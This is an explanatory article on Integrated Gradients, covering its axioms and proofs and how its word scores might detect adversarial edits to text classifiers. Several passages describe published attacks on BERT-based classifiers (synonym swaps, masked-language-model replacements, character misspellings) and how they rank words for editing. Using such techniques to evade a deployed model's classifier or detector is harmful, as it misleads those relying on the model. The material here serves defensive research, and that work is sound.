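# Integrated Gradients for explaining text classifiers and detecting adversarial inputs

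## Text classifiers, adversarial text and feature attribution

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published Integrated Gradients in 2017 as a method for explaining individual outputs of a neural network. It computes an attribution for each part of an input, a score for how much that part contributed to the output. The method requires only the network's gradients (the rates at which the output changes as the input changes), so it applies to both images and text.

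When applied to text, Integrated Gradients is usually used to explain a classifier, a program that sorts texts into predefined categories such as positive and negative reviews. It gives each word of a review a share of the prediction, which can be positive or negative. In "a dull film with a superb ending", "superb" would probably count towards the positive category and "dull" against it.

Someone debugging a classifier needs these scores to identify the words that drove the prediction. Researchers also use the scores in security. Small edits to a text can make a classifier change its label, and several defences look for traces of such edits in the attributions. The method could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other. A defence only needs edited and clean texts to produce different scores, which could happen even if the scores are inaccurate explanations of the prediction. Even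 perfectly accurate scores would be useless for defence if they looked the same for edited and clean texts.

### From words to class scores

A neural network computes with numbers, so the first step is to split the text into tokens, the units that the model takes as input. In older word-level models, each token is a word. These models have a fixed dictionary and often a single "unknown" entry for every word outside it (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*). BERT, a language model that many of the experiments adapt into a classifier, keeps most words whole and splits rare ones into pieces (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020, *BERT-ATTACK*).

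The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of typically a few hundred numbers. Tokens that occur in similar contexts get nearby vectors. This is useful but can be misleading, because words with opposite meanings also occur in similar contexts. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) give "fast" and "slow" as an example in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*.

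The remaining layers turn the embeddings into one number per category, called a logit. A function called softmax converts the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label is the category with the highest probability. If a review gets a logit of 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative", the probabilities are about 82% and 18%. If the positive logit were 6.0, the probability would be 99.6%, and raising the logit to 8.0 would add less than half a percentage point. It therefore matters whether an explanation is about the logit or the probability, because a word can change the logit a lot but barely change the probability when the classifier is already confident.

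The gradient of a class score with respect to an embedding measures how the score responds to small changes in that embedding. It is itself a vector, with one slope for each number in the embedding. If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $\Delta$ is a small change to it, then

$$z_k(e_i + \Delta) \approx z_k(e_i) + \nabla_{e_i} z_k \cdot \Delta$$

If an embedding has two numbers and the logit's gradient with respect to them is (3, −1), raising the first number by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.3. Raising both by 0.1 raises the logit by only about 0.2, because the increase in the second number lowers it by about 0.1.

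Words are discrete, as Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, so a classifier's output has no gradient with respect to a word itself. Gradients are instead taken with respect to the word's embedding. The network can compute an output for a vector one per cent of the way from the embedding of "good" to that of "bad", but that vector corresponds to no word. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at many such intermediate points, which causes some of the difficulties in applying it to language.

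Ranking words by gradient also requires reducing each gradient vector to a single number, and papers do this differently. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) averages the vector's entries. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) takes the vector's length, and adds up the lengths when a word consists of several pieces. A length is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word supports or counts against a label. Roth and colleagues raise the more basic concern that a gradient predicts the effect of a change well only if the model is close to linear around the input and the rest of the text stays fixed. In most cases, probably neither condition holds. Swapping one word for another is also a large change in embedding space.

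### Text edited to fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input edited so that a person reads it the same way but the classifier gives it a different label. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) require that the classifier's output change after the edit and that a similarity score between the original and edited texts stay above a threshold. The classifier under attack is called the victim classifier.

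Alzantot and colleagues give the example of a film review that complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot". The classifier they attacked labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" and made two less striking substitutions elsewhere. The classifier then labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence, although a human reader would still see it as negative.

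The effect also occurs in strong models. Jin and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier that labelled 90.9% of film reviews correctly. The attack changed only about 6% of the words but reduced the classifier's accuracy to 13.6%.

The attacks in later experiments differ mainly in where the new words come from. One family substitutes synonyms. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. TextFooler, from Jin and colleagues, takes them from embeddings built to place synonyms close together, then checks the part of speech and the similarity of the whole sentence. The attack of Alzantot and colleagues also substitutes synonyms but uses a genetic search, which keeps a population of edited versions and recombines the promising ones over several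 generations.

A second family of attacks gets its replacements from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks. Examples are BERT-Attack (Li et al.) and BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), which can insert words as well as replace them. The results read more naturally because the model uses the surrounding sentence, but a fluent replacement can still change the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that the model may well predict "bad" as a replacement for "good" in "the food was good", so they filter its suggestions with a similarity measure.

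DeepWordBug, from Gao and colleagues, edits characters within words, changing "heart" to "herat" in one of their examples. A person can easily overlook the typo, but the misspelled word may be missing from a word-level model's vocabulary, in which case the model treats it as "unknown". A model that splits rare words into pieces tends to break it into odd fragments.

These edits may not always preserve the meaning of the text, as the definition requires. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 of their edited reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. Jin and colleagues report 92% agreement between people's labels for original and edited sentences from film reviews. On three datasets, Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators gave the right sentiment for 90 to 96% of the originals, but for only 79 to 83% of the texts edited by TextFooler and 84 to 85% of those in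 which BAE had replaced words. So in some of the texts that count as adversarial in experiments, the meaning changed or became less clear, which partly justifies the change in the classifier's prediction.

### Why importance scores might reveal an attack

PWWS, TextFooler, BAE, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug all start by ranking the words of the text by importance to the victim classifier, then change mainly the highest-ranked words. This is the most common search order in the survey by Roth and colleagues, who list eleven papers that use it. The five attacks rank words without gradients, by removing or blanking out a word and measuring how the classifier's output changes, so their rankings are perturbation-based attributions.

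If attacks concentrate on the words that matter most to the classifier, a defender can use importance scores to decide which words to check for tampering. Shen and colleagues support this idea with a short derivation for an attack that shifts each embedding a step in the direction that favours the wrong label. By the chain rule, the size of the step for each word is proportional to the gradient of the class score with respect to that word, so the words with large gradients move furthest. The derivation is sound for that kind of attack, but it is more an analogy than a proof for the attacks above, which choose among whole words or misspellings.

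The argument has another gap, because the attacker ranks the words of the original text, while the defender sees only the edited text. The attacker replaced "terrible" with "horrific" because "terrible" pushed the classifier towards "negative", but it does not follow that "horrific" now ranks high among the reasons for "positive". The new label may instead depend on other words in the review whose influence is no longer offset, and only experiments can show which is the case.

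Jin and colleagues tested how much attacks depend on ranking words by having TextFooler pick words at random while changing the same proportion of the text. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy after the attack was 11.5% with ranking and 68.3% without it. On news items, the figures were 12.5% and 80.8%. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) found much smaller differences. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, with synonyms from WordNet, random order succeeded on 53.9% of texts and four kinds of ranking on 53.7 to 58.2%. The gap was wider with a more permissive source of synonyms, where random order succeeded on 72.3% of texts and the rankings on 77.6 to 95.1%.

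The two results conflict less than they seem to. Jin and colleagues fixed the proportion of changed words, whereas Yoo and colleagues let each attack continue until it succeeded or had tried every word. Ranking probably serves mostly to reduce the number of edits. An attack in random order can often still succeed, and its edits will then fall on important and unimportant words alike. The genetic search, for example, picks words at random, favouring those with many close synonyms, although it then keeps the versions that move the classifier most. An importance-based defence can therefore plausibly look for edits concentrated on important words, but an attacker does not need to concentrate them there.

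### Datasets and measures

The experiments repeatedly use four datasets. IMDB, Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, consists of strongly positive or negative film reviews. SST-2, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, is used for the same task but has much shorter texts. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built Yelp polarity and AG News for *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*. Yelp polarity takes its labels from the star ratings of customer reviews, and AG News joins the title and description of each news article. The lengths below come from Jin and colleagues and from Moraliyage, Kulawardana and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence with Integrated Gradients for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. The two sources' counts differ slightly.

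| Dataset | Task | Training / test texts | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 / 25,000 | 215–227 |
| Yelp polarity | Customer reviews, positive or negative | 560,000 / 38,000 | 152 |
| SST-2 | Short film review texts, positive or negative | 67,349 / 1,821 | 19 |
| AG News | News items: world, sports, business, science and technology | 120,000 / 7,600 | 38–43 |

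Text length affects the detection of adversarial edits. BERT-Attack changed 4.4% of the words in IMDB reviews, or nine to ten words out of more than two hundred, and 15.4% of the words in AG News, or six to seven out of about forty. A detector for long reviews therefore has to find a few edits in mostly unchanged text, whereas the edits make up a much larger share of a short text.

A detector labels each incoming text as adversarial or clean. True positives (TP) are adversarial texts that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. False positives (FP) are clean texts that it flags by mistake, and true negatives (TN) are clean texts that it lets through. Suppose a detector receives 500 adversarial and 500 clean texts, and flags 400 of the former and 50 of the latter:

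| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all texts labelled correctly | (TP + TN) / all texts | 85% |
| Recall | Share of adversarial texts flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that are adversarial | TP / (TP + FP) | 89% |
| False positive rate | Share of clean texts flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 84% |

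In this literature, "accuracy" can describe either the victim classifier or the detector. A victim classifier's accuracy is the share of texts it assigns to the right category, so a successful attack lowers it. A detector's accuracy is the share of texts it correctly identifies as adversarial or clean.

Recall is measured only on adversarial texts and the false positive rate only on clean ones, so both stay the same if adversarial texts become rarer and nothing else changes. Precision and F1 change, and accuracy generally does too. Experimenters choose the mix of texts in a test set. Tuck and Verma, for example, balance their data between adversarial and clean texts, and keep only the adversarial texts that fooled the victim classifier.

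## How Integrated Gradients divides a prediction among its inputs

### A feature that matters but has no gradient

If a model's output is flat around the actual input, the gradient there is zero, even for a feature on which the whole prediction depends. This is the problem of saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a tiny network that has one input and one ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

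$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Suppose a model has one input, $x$, and its output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Only $x$ changed, so it should get all the credit. But the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so an attribution that uses only this slope gives $x$ nothing, even if the slope is multiplied by the input value.

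Text classifiers saturate too, because changes in the logits barely affect the probability once the classifier is confident. With two categories, this shrinks the gradients of all words by the same factor, without changing their ranking. Saturation inside the network can affect some words more than others, which can change the ranking.

Integrated Gradients takes the slope at many points between the baseline and the input, averages these slopes, and multiplies the average by the distance between the two. With four steps, the points in the example are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others (at the kink itself, common software uses 0). The average is 0.25 and the distance is 2, so the score is 0.5. More steps bring it closer to the correct value of 1:

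| Steps | Points with slope 1 | Average slope | Score for $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 49 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 300 | 149 | 0.497 | 0.993 |
| Exact integral | half of the path | 0.5 | 1 |

### Definition and computation

Let $F$ be the model's output for one category, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ the input and $x'$ the baseline. In a text classifier, each $x_i$ is one number in one token's embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of $x_i$ as

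$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ grows from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope of the model's output with respect to $x_i$ along that line, and the factor in front is the change in $x_i$ from baseline to input. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input therefore gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it.

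*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through an example with two features, $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), so both features equal $\alpha$ along the straight line between them. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages ½ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Each feature gets a score of ½, and the two scores add up to the output of 1.

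A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

One gradient computation yields the slopes for all features, so a longer text does not need more gradient computations. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise developers to check that the attributions roughly add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, and to use more steps if they do not.

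With 20 steps, the toy network's score is still off by 10%, so 20 can be too few even for a very simple function. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error. If $g(\alpha)$ is the quantity under the integral and $\alpha_0, \alpha_1, \dots$ are the sample points, the error is at most about

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_i \left| g'(\alpha_i) \right| (\alpha_{i+1} - \alpha_i)^2$$

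Doubling the number of equally spaced steps roughly halves this bound. The error is largest where the gradient changes quickly, and the paper's algorithm places the sample points to minimize the bound.

Language models can need many more steps than the 2017 advice suggests. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, compared a prompt with 128 baselines. It used 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations in the final calculation.

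The check on the sum is useful, but it can miss errors in individual scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the summed attributions and $F(x) - F(x')$ equals the numerical error of the path integral as a whole, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose a model computes $f(x_1) - f(x_2)$ with the function $f$ from above, and both features go from 0 to 2. Twenty steps give scores of 0.9 and −0.9, where the exact values are 1 and −1. The scores add up to 0, which is exactly the change in output, so the check misses that each score is off by 10%. A developer can guard against this by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the individual scores change.

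### Why the scores add up

The property behind the check is completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write the output along the line as a function of $\alpha$ alone:

$$g(\alpha) = F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big), \qquad g(0) = F(x'), \qquad g(1) = F(x)$$

By the chain rule, the slope of $g$ is the sum of the slopes for the individual features, each times the distance that the feature travels:

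$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, the total change in output. Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the attributions:

$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

If a review has a positive-class probability of 0.95 and the baseline has 0.50, the scores for that class add up to the difference, 0.45. They add up to roughly the whole prediction only if the baseline's output is close to zero, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues recommend such a baseline.

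The derivation requires $F$ to be smooth enough, and the 2017 paper assumed that $F$ is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not sufficient. Cantor's staircase, for example, is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. They prove completeness under two stricter conditions. The output must change by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved, and the gradient must exist at almost every point of the path. The second condition can fail even for a simple function such as $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For practical networks this is mostly a technicality, since a path is unlikely to run along a kink for its whole length.

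### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms, properties that any attribution method should have. They had found no experimental test that could distinguish errors in the attribution from errors in the model. If someone blanks out the highest-scoring pixels of an image and the model's confidence drops, the scores may have been right, or the confidence may have dropped because the model was never trained on images with missing pixels.

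The table lists the axioms for an attribution method $A$, where $A_i(F)$ is the score of feature $i$ for the model $F$, with the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$ held fixed.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score | If $x_j = x'_j$ for all $j \neq i$ and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $A_i(F) \neq 0$ |
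| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | If $\partial F / \partial x_i = 0$ everywhere, then $A_i(F) = 0$ |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores | If $F(z) = G(z)$ for all $z$, then $A(F) = A(G)$ |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores | $A(aF + bG) = aA(F) + bA(G)$ |
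| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output | $\sum_i A_i(F) = F(x) - F(x')$ |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores | If swapping $x_i$ and $x_j$ never changes $F$, $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $A_i(F) = A_j(F)$ |

Integrated Gradients satisfies all six properties. Implementation invariance holds because the formula uses only the gradients of $F$, which do not depend on how a network computes $F$. Linearity and sensitivity (b) follow from the rules for derivatives. Sensitivity (a) follows from completeness because, when the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, the other features get zero attribution and that feature's attribution must equal the whole change in the output.

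Plain gradients violate sensitivity (a), as the toy network shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass the prediction score backwards through the layers, violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

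The two networks differ internally but produce the same output for any given input. For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the two input values scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. The other two methods give different scores for each network.

### From cost sharing to paths

The formula predates its use on neural networks. Economists call it Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, after a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley on games with a continuum of players. *Potential, Consistency, and Cost Allocation Prices* credits Billera, Heath and Raanan with turning that theory into a way to set prices. In a cost-sharing problem, $x_i$ is the amount that participant $i$ demands and $F(x)$ is the cost of meeting all the demands together.

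Suppose two participants share a cost of $(x_1 + x_2)^2$ and their demands are 1 and 3, so the total bill is 16. At full demand, one more unit costs about 8. Charging that price for every unit would raise 32, twice the bill. Aumann–Shapley pricing instead scales all demands up from zero in proportion and charges the average cost of an extra unit along the way, which is 4. The participants then pay 4 and 12, which covers the bill exactly. Integrated Gradients is the same method with features in place of participants and a baseline in place of zero demand. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011), which Sundararajan co-wrote, had already treated attribution as cost sharing. It proves a uniqueness result for a restricted class of functions and shows that the result fails outside that class.

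Scaling everything in proportion is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. Any path $\gamma(t)$ that starts at $x'$ and ends at $x$ defines an attribution method of its own, called a path method:

$$A^{\gamma}_i(F) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\, \gamma_i'(t)\, dt$$

Completeness holds for all of these paths, by the same derivation as before, but the division among the features depends on the path. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this for $x_1 x_2$ with paths across a square from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score of $x_1$ is the area under the path, and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. The diagonal gives ½ to each. A path that raises $x_1$ to 1 and then raises $x_2$ has no area under it, so $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1.

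### The uniqueness claim and its correction

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line in two steps. They claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, citing a theorem from Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004). They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. In the square, a path that stays below the diagonal gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ unequal areas, although they play the same role in the product. A path that crosses the diagonal might give them equal areas, so the proof uses a function that behaves like the product only on a stretch where the path stays on one side of the diagonal.

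Both steps have gaps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that cost shares are never negative. Neither assumption holds for a classifier, because its output can fall when a feature grows and its attributions must be able to be negative.

Their counterexample is again $x_1 x_2$, now with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and then to (1, 0). The second leg gives $x_1$ a score of 1, and the third gives $x_2$ a score of −1. The scores sum to 0, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But $x_2$ is 0 in both the baseline and the input, so a score of −1 makes little sense. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which each feature moves in one direction,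 and no average of monotone paths could produce a negative score here.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. With this axiom, the methods that remain are exactly the averages over monotone paths. The proof covers models with continuous gradients and extends under some conditions to networks with ReLUs. This family of methods is still large and includes the Shapley value, which is an average over paths that change one feature at a time.

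The second step has a gap because the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight in those cases and curved in most others, so it preserves symmetry without being the straight line. They call their example artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines. But the axiom rarely applies to text, because two numbers in different embeddings are rarely equal, and a model that takes word order into account rarely treats them as interchangeable. On its own, the axiom therefore barely constrains the path for a modern text classifier.

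Researchers also disagree about which methods preserve symmetry. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which adapts the path to the model's gradients, includes a symmetry proof, whereas Sarpong and Commey list the property as lost. The proof concerns paths on which interchangeable features stay equal at every point, so the method's symmetry depends on whether the adaptive path always moves such features together.

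*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) adds a second axiom to symmetry, called affine scale invariance. It requires that scores stay the same when a feature is converted to other units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model is adjusted to match. With suitable units, any baseline becomes all zeros, and any input that differs from it in every feature becomes all ones. All features then have equal values, so symmetry applies to every pair and allows only the straight path from baseline to input. Integrated Gradients is therefore the only monotone path method that satisfies both axioms. The numbers in an embedding have no natural units, so the second axiom seems reasonable for text.

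Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms, some of which do not assume a path. One set includes proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the features when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero, as in the cost example. They admit that this requirement looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. Another characterisation starts from products of powers of the features. For $x_1^{100} x_2$, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a hundred times the score of $x_2$, while the Shapley value splits the output equally between them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best for all purposes. The uniqueness of Integrated Gradients now has rigorous proofs, but it matters only to someone who wants the particular axioms they assume.

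### What the axioms leave open

The axioms determine how to divide the change in output from a given baseline to the input, but not which baseline to use. Sarpong and Commey show that changing the baseline for $x_1 x_2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores at (1, 1) from (½, ½) to (0, 1), with the same model and prediction. The path is also a choice, unless one accepts the extra axioms. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) offers a proof that axioms force the path formula once a smooth path is chosen, and treats the choice of path as the remaining question.

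The axioms also do not guarantee that a score predicts what happens when a feature changes. In the product example, each feature has a score of ½, but setting either one back to 0 lowers the output by 1. Small changes are no easier to predict. Consider three models with one feature, again with baseline 0 and input 2:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Effect of a small increase at 2 |
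|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| $2x$ up to $x = 1$, then $3 - x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

All three must have the same score, because completeness depends only on the two endpoints. The middle row is the toy network from the beginning. Integrated Gradients gives its feature the credit that the gradient misses, although the gradient correctly shows that a small change at 2 would not affect the output.

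Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalize this to all methods that are complete and linear. (Here, linear means that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.) Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether raising a feature increases or decreases the output. In the worst case over possible models, the rates of correct answers under the two hypotheses add up to at most one, the same total a coin toss gives. The proof works because, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. It assumes that the baseline lies outside the region of interest and that the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of neural networks does.

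Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem does not show that trained networks behave this badly. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard table and image datasets, then tested whether the scores could be used to predict the effect of raising a feature or to identify which features the output was sensitive to. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, performed close to random guessing on both tasks. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

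Bilodeau and colleagues did not run tests on text, where the changes of interest are also different. When an attacker replaces "terrible" with "horrific", the new embedding is usually neither very close to the old one nor equal to the baseline, so the score of "terrible" does not directly measure the effect of the swap. To find the effect of specific changes, they recommend making the changes and running the model on the results.

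## From embedding scores to word scores

Because words are discrete, Integrated Gradients follows a path in embedding space and returns one score for every number in every embedding. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, has 768 numbers per token, so a text of 256 tokens gets 196,608 scores. Combining these into one score per word requires several decisions, some of which change the result.

### The procedure

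The user first picks the output to explain. In the software library Alibi, documented in Seldon's *IntegratedGradients*, this can be either the true class or the predicted one. A defender against adversarial text does not know the true class, so must use the predicted one. A positive score then means that a word supports the predicted label, whatever that label is. In Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a DistilBERT classifier labels "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you" as negative, and "dislike" gets a positive score while "love" gets a negative one.

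The output can be a probability or a logit. With two categories the probabilities add up to one, so the scores for "positive" are the scores for "negative" with the signs reversed. With logits, a word that raises both equally gets a positive score for either class, even though it has no effect on the probabilities. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, compute attributions for the difference between two logits, which gives such a word a score of zero. The drawback of probabilities is that they saturate, so the scores depend mostly on the part of the path where the classifier is still unsure.

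The chosen class should also stay the same along the path. *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial for the Captum library, explains a question-answering model that marks where the answer starts and ends in a passage. The tutorial's code takes the highest start score at each point of the path. Near the baseline, that score may belong to a different position from the one the model finally picks. The attributions then explain why the highest score rose, which is not quite the same as why the model picked that position.

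Next, the model embeds the text, and the user builds a baseline of the same length. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros for each word. The two tutorials instead use the embedding of the padding token, which extends short texts to a fixed length. BERT's embeddings also encode each token's position. If the baseline and the input use the same positions, only the word's identity changes along the path, and position gets no separate credit.

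BERT adds a marker at the start of each text and a separator at the end. Both tutorials keep these special tokens in the baseline, so they are the same in the baseline and the input and score exactly zero. Otherwise, they can receive much of the attribution. In *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), most of the attributions for a BERT-based essay scorer fell on the special tokens. A zero score that results from this choice of baseline does not mean that the model ignores the token.

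Seldon's recipe also holds the "unknown" token fixed, which is risky for detecting attacks. In a word-level model, a misspelling can turn a word into "unknown". The edited word then automatically gets a score of zero, even if it caused the label to change.

The software then applies the formula to all the embeddings together, which gives one vector of scores per token. The user reduces each vector to a single number, then combines the scores for the pieces of each split word. Captum's tutorial skips this last step, so "empower" appears as "em" and "power" with separate scores. Adding the two scores keeps the total unchanged, whereas averaging them would shrink the scores of split words. Misspelled words are often split, so the merging rule matters for attacks that edit characters.

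### A worked example: "not good"

A model with two switches is enough to show what the scores mean. Let $a$ be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, let $b$ do the same for "good", and let the logit for "positive" be

$$f(a, b) = 2b - 3ab$$

"Good" alone gets a logit of 2, "not" alone gets 0, and "not good" gets −1. The path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) raises both switches together, so $a = b = \alpha$. The scores are the average slopes along this path:

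$$\mathrm{IG}_{\text{not}} = \int_0^1 -3\alpha \, d\alpha = -1.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_{\text{good}} = \int_0^1 (2 - 3\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0.5$$

The two words' scores add up to −1, the change in the logit. "Good" gets all of its own effect of 2, and each word gets half of their joint effect of −3.

The plain gradients at the input are −3 for "not" and −1 for "good". The gradient for "good" is negative because "not" is fully present at the input, so more of "good" lowers the logit. Integrated Gradients gives "good" a positive score because it averages gradients along the whole path. Until $\alpha$ reaches two thirds, more of "good" raises the logit, and these positive gradients outweigh the negative ones in the last third.

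Both signs are correct, but we can't tell from either pair of numbers that the words interact. A score of 0.5 for "good" could equally come from a mildly positive word whose effect doesn't depend on "not". Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features. The scores would also change if we used another baseline or measured importance by removing each word.

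### Reducing a vector to one number

In a real model, each switch is an embedding. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, $e'_i$ its baseline, and $\bar g_i$ the average gradient along the path. The signed sum of the token's scores is

$$s_i = \sum_j \mathrm{IG}_{ij} = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \bar g_i$$

*Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) defines a token's attribution this way, and both tutorials start with the same sum. It preserves completeness, because summing the numbers by token first does not change the total.

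Suppose that each word in "not good" has an embedding of two numbers, that both numbers rise by 1 along the path, and that the scores are (−0.75, −0.75) for "not" and (2, −1.5) for "good". The common reductions give:

| Reduction | "not" | "good" | Total | Keeps the sign | Keeps completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| Mean | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | Yes | Only after multiplying by the embedding size |
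| Sum of absolute values (L1 norm) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 | No | No |
| Vector length (L2 norm) | 1.06 | 2.5 | 3.56 | No | No |

The mean ranks the words in the same order as the signed sum because it divides every score by the same number. The last two reductions rank "good" above "not", although the signed sum for "not" has three times the magnitude. This is because the 2 and −1.5 for "good" mostly cancel in the signed sum but not in these two reductions.

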